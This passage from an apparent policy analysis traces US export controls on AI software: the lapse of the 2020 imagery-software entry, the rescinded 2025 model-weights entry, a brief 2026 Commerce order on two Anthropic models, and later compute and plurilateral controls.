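- **Decisions of 2021.** BIS would have had no reason in January 2022 to seek another year for negotiations if members had already accepted the proposal. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) put the remaining 2021 decisions into US law on 24 February 2023, which, as BakerHostetler's *US Department of Commerce Updates the Commerce Control List* notes, completed that round.
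- **Decisions of 2022.** The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) implemented these on 18 October 2023. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Dual-Use Export Controls Updated*, a law firm's summary, lists 14 affected entries. Only one, 4D001, is a software entry, and it belongs to the category for computers.

The 2022 Plenary ended only five weeks before the temporary control on the imagery software was due to expire. Even if members had accepted the proposal, BIS would have had to implement it unusually fast to avoid a gap in the control. BIS took eight months to implement the four urgent items from 2021, and more than ten months to implement the decisions of 2022.

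There is no published account of whether any members objected to the proposal, or which ones did. The Arrangement keeps its deliberations confidential, and its chair's statements report what members adopted but not what they rejected. Members have often struggled to agree on public statements, and the UK government (2018), which chaired the Plenary that year, reported that they had failed for the fifth year running to reach consensus on a joint one. It is also unknown whether the United States revised its text or withdrew the proposal before the September vote.

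The proposal may have failed without meeting strong opposition. Nearly half the proposals in the 2019 review also failed, before the pandemic and the full-scale war between two members. Brockmann attributes the regimes' slow progress on emerging technologies partly to disagreement and partly to the difficulty of writing entries that do not quickly become obsolete. The US text risked becoming obsolete because it covered only convolutional networks, and developers could already build image-recognition software with other designs.

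## The end of the control and later attempts to control AI models

The control on imagery software ended in January 2023, three years after it began. BIS does not seem to have announced this, and the entry still appears in the regulations. Someone who looks up 0D521 No. 1 today could easily conclude that the software still needs a licence.

### Whether the entry is still in force

The table of temporary entries lists 6 January 2023 as the date on which the imagery software becomes EAR99, "unless reclassified in another ECCN or the 0Y521 classification is reissued". Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg accordingly gave 5 January as the last day of the second extension.

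To keep the software under control, the Under Secretary could have extended the entry beyond three years, or BIS could have listed the software again or moved it to a permanent ECCN. Each would have required a rule in the Federal Register, so a search there would show whether any of these happened.

The notes under the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) table list the rules that have amended it. In a copy checked on 25 June 2026, the latest is the extension of 6 January 2022. A later extension or a fresh listing is therefore very unlikely. The notes do not quite rule out a move to a permanent ECCN, because BIS might have added the software elsewhere and forgotten to update the table.

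BIS's lists of rules for 2022 and 2023 include none that moves the imagery software to another entry. The last rule in *Published 2022* (2022), on a Russian mercenary company, dates from 21 December, and the first in *Published 2023* (2023), on toxins and biological equipment, appeared on 17 January. BIS therefore published no rules in the two weeks before the deadline. A rule from 2024 or later could have created a new control, but it could not have prevented the old one from lapsing.

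The software's classification would expire automatically if Wassenaar did not adopt the control, so BIS did not have to do anything. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2020) described this automatic expiry, but in the same note it wrote that BIS "will reclassify" the software as EAR99, which sounds as if BIS had to act.

The entry is still in print, but that is little evidence that the control still applies, because BIS has left an older entry in the table long after its control lapsed. BIS listed the XBS Epoxy system, which hides components from X-rays, on 16 November 2015, with an EAR99 date of 16 November 2016. No amendment extended it. BIS amended the table in April 2018, more than a year after that date, but did not remove the epoxy entry. It was still there in June 2026.

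The first slots for equipment and technology and the second slot for materials are marked "Reserved", so BIS has probably removed entries from them too. The table does not show whether BIS moved those entries to permanent ECCNs or let them lapse.

BIS gave no reason for letting the imagery control end. To extend it, Alan Estevez, then Under Secretary, would have had to determine that a longer control was in the national interest, and he may have decided against it or never considered it. The agency was busy at the time with sanctions on Russia and new controls on advanced chips, but it still pursued a control on another emerging technology, the automated peptide synthesiser, a machine that assembles short chains of amino acids. It asked for public comments on these machines under Section 1758 in September 2022 and proposed a control in April 2023. BIS had called the imagery software an emerging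 technology too, in January 2022, and could have started the same process for it. It did not, which suggests that officials no longer saw much value in the control, though this is a guess.

### What EAR99 status leaves in place

From 6 January 2023, an American company could sell its imagery software without a licence to a survey office in Brazil or a property developer in China, as long as the customer was not on a restricted list. It could also let most foreign employees in the United States read the source code. The temporary entry no longer made the software a critical technology, which removed one ground for a CFIUS review.

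EAR99 is still a form of control, though Hogan Lovells (2020) called it the lowest level under the EAR. Embargoes still apply, so the company could not freely sell the program to Iran. It also has to check its customers against the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American items. For example, in a rule of 21 December 2022 on Wagner, the Russian mercenary company, BIS said it would refuse licences for everything subject to the EAR except EAR99 food and medicine, wherever in the world Wagner was. The rule would have covered imagery software whether it was classified as 0D521 or EAR99.

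The rules on military customers left a larger gap. In January 2023 they covered everything subject to the EAR for Russia and Belarus, but for China they covered only items under listed ECCNs, which excluded EAR99 software. A stricter rule for military-intelligence organisations did cover EAR99 items. An exporter therefore needed a licence to supply the software to a Chinese military unit that analysed satellite photographs for intelligence, but not necessarily to one that used it for another purpose. While 0D521 was in force, exporters had needed a licence for both.

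### The 2025 control on model weights

In January 2025, BIS tried to control AI models themselves. Its rule, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, created ECCN 4E091 for model weights, the learned numbers that determine what a trained model does. Anyone who obtains the weights and has suitable computers can run the model without paying to train it. The imagery entry had covered a tool for training a detector but apparently not the finished detector, whereas ECCN 4E091 covered only the finished model.

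BIS also described the item differently, by applying the new entry to models trained with at least 10^26 computational operations instead of listing functions. If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, a company with 30,000 such chips would perform 1.2 × 10^19 per second and reach the threshold after about 96 days. A developer can estimate the number of operations from its own records, which makes the entry easier to apply than the undefined terms of 2020.

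A threshold based on training operations measures the computation used to train a model rather than what the model can do. As training methods improve, a developer can build an equally capable model with fewer operations and stay below the threshold. A developer could also avoid the 2020 imagery control by using a transformer, but that meant changing the product.

The control did not cover open-weight models, whose developers let anyone download the weights, because published software and technology are generally not subject to the EAR. A company would therefore have needed a licence to send its weights to one foreign customer, but not to post them for the whole world. Even if the control had covered published weights, BIS would have had little means of enforcing it. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose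 control of weights once they publish them.

The control did not depend on agreement in any regime. According to a 2026 client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, the Diffusion Rule would have set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced computing items that sorted countries into tiers. Industry and American allies protested. In May 2025, under the Trump administration, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it.

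The announcement did not remove the rule from the regulations, and Morrison Foerster describes the period that followed as one of uncertainty about which parts were still valid. The uncertainty lasted a year and a half, until BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026 and confirmed that BIS had never enforced it. The rescission deleted ECCN 4E091, so the Commerce Control List no longer has an entry for the weights of advanced AI models.

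### The June 2026 order to Anthropic

The Commerce Department can restrict a particular model even if no control-list entry covers it. On 12 June 2026 it told the AI company Anthropic that it needed a licence to export two models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. Khawam writes that Anthropic disabled both models for all its customers because it could not check every user's nationality in real time.

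According to Anthropic, the government was concerned about a possible way around the safeguards that limited Fable 5's use in certain cybersecurity tasks, such as finding flaws in software. The law firm Greenberg Traurig reports that Anthropic considered the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) noted that the government did not publish the order when it issued it.

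The order lasted 18 days. Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that the Commerce Department lifted it after reviewing the national security concerns. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the 30 June letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company that a licence was "no longer required", including for deemed exports.

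The order named two products, so Anthropic did not have to count functions or argue about the word "geospatial", as it might have under the 2020 control. It was harder to determine what counted as exporting the models, because Anthropic's customers used them over the internet and did not receive the weights. BIS had long held that a company does not export software by running it on an American server for foreign users, as long as they cannot download it and receive no code, licence key or controlled technology. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley, traces this view through several advisory opinions. Under that view, an ordinary customer abroad who typed a question to Fable 5 received no export. The order nevertheless treated foreign access as needing a licence, which was either a change of position or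 a use of some other power.

The government also did not need to consult allies or propose anything to an export control regime. The order applied to British and Japanese customers just as it did to Chinese ones.

The government may since have set up a more regular system. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) described a Trump administration framework for AI models as de facto licensing. Unlike the 2020 entry, which BIS defined badly but did publish, the framework was still unpublished in mid-October, and it was unclear which models it covered or whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

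### Controlling computing power instead

The rule that abolished the model-weights entry in November 2026 also introduced new controls on the computing power that developers need to train and run models. An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced AI chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will supply a large amount of computing power to certain companies. These are companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

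Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed that accounts for the precision of the calculations. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them would reach the threshold. The rule adds up the capacity of linked data centres, which makes it harder to stay below the limit by dividing the work between sites. BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those online shops use to suggest products.

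This approach does not require a description of the model. A Chinese company that rents the chips could be training an image detector, a chatbot or something not yet invented, and the exporter would not have to classify it. Chips are also physical goods, so a company cannot email them abroad. But the control covers much more civilian work than the 2020 entry did, and it does nothing about models that already exist.

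BIS imposed the new controls regardless of whether other governments adopted them. It added a licence requirement for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because it saw a high risk that buyers there would divert them. It also said it would watch for countries that tolerated evasion and might respond with import restrictions or further licence requirements.

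### Matching controls outside Wassenaar

Instead of acting alone or waiting for all 42 Wassenaar members, the United States could have a smaller group of governments each put the same control into their own laws. BIS was already moving in this direction as the imagery control ran out. In December 2022, it asked the public how the United States and Japan could make their export controls "more convergent", including those on emerging technologies. A year later, BIS proposed to make more licence exceptions available to allies and partners.

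In September 2024, BIS made this a general method by issuing a rule that controlled quantum computers, some chip-making equipment and technology, and certain metal 3D printers. Several partners already controlled these items or were about to. Exporters could send an item without a licence to a country that had adopted an equivalent control. This gave governments a reason to join, since their companies could then buy American products more easily, and no single government could stop the others from joining. In September 2025, the European Union similarly added quantum computers and chip-making equipment to its own list, although Wassenaar members had not agreed on them.

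Matching controls agreed among a few governments would have suited the imagery software better than the Wassenaar proposal did, if the main producers were in allied countries. BIS could have tried to agree a text with such a group in 2020, when the Wassenaar Arrangement did not formally convene. But matching controls leave out many of the states that a full regime would bind, and they can diverge as each government amends its own text. The 2024 rule did not cover AI software, and neither the model-weights entry nor the Anthropic order used this approach.

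Wassenaar members have continued to change their lists, so Russia cannot have blocked every update. A refusal to list quantum computers is consistent with Russia accepting routine changes but resisting those that would restrict its own access to important technology.

Other regimes have found it easier to agree. In January 2023, eleven days after the imagery control lapsed, BIS added four marine toxins to the US list after the Australia Group agreed to control them, and it linked the addition to Section 1758. The Australia Group also works by consensus, but Russia is not a member.

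An AI entry at Wassenaar would need the consent of Russia and of the states whose companies develop AI. The United States deleted ECCN 4E091, its entry for model weights, in November 2026. This suggests that members had not agreed to control weights by then, since the United States would otherwise have had good reason to keep an entry for them. Wassenaar members can still list specialised software, as they did with chip-design software in 2021, but a general AI model has far more civilian users, and many governments would have to explain a restriction to their own companies.
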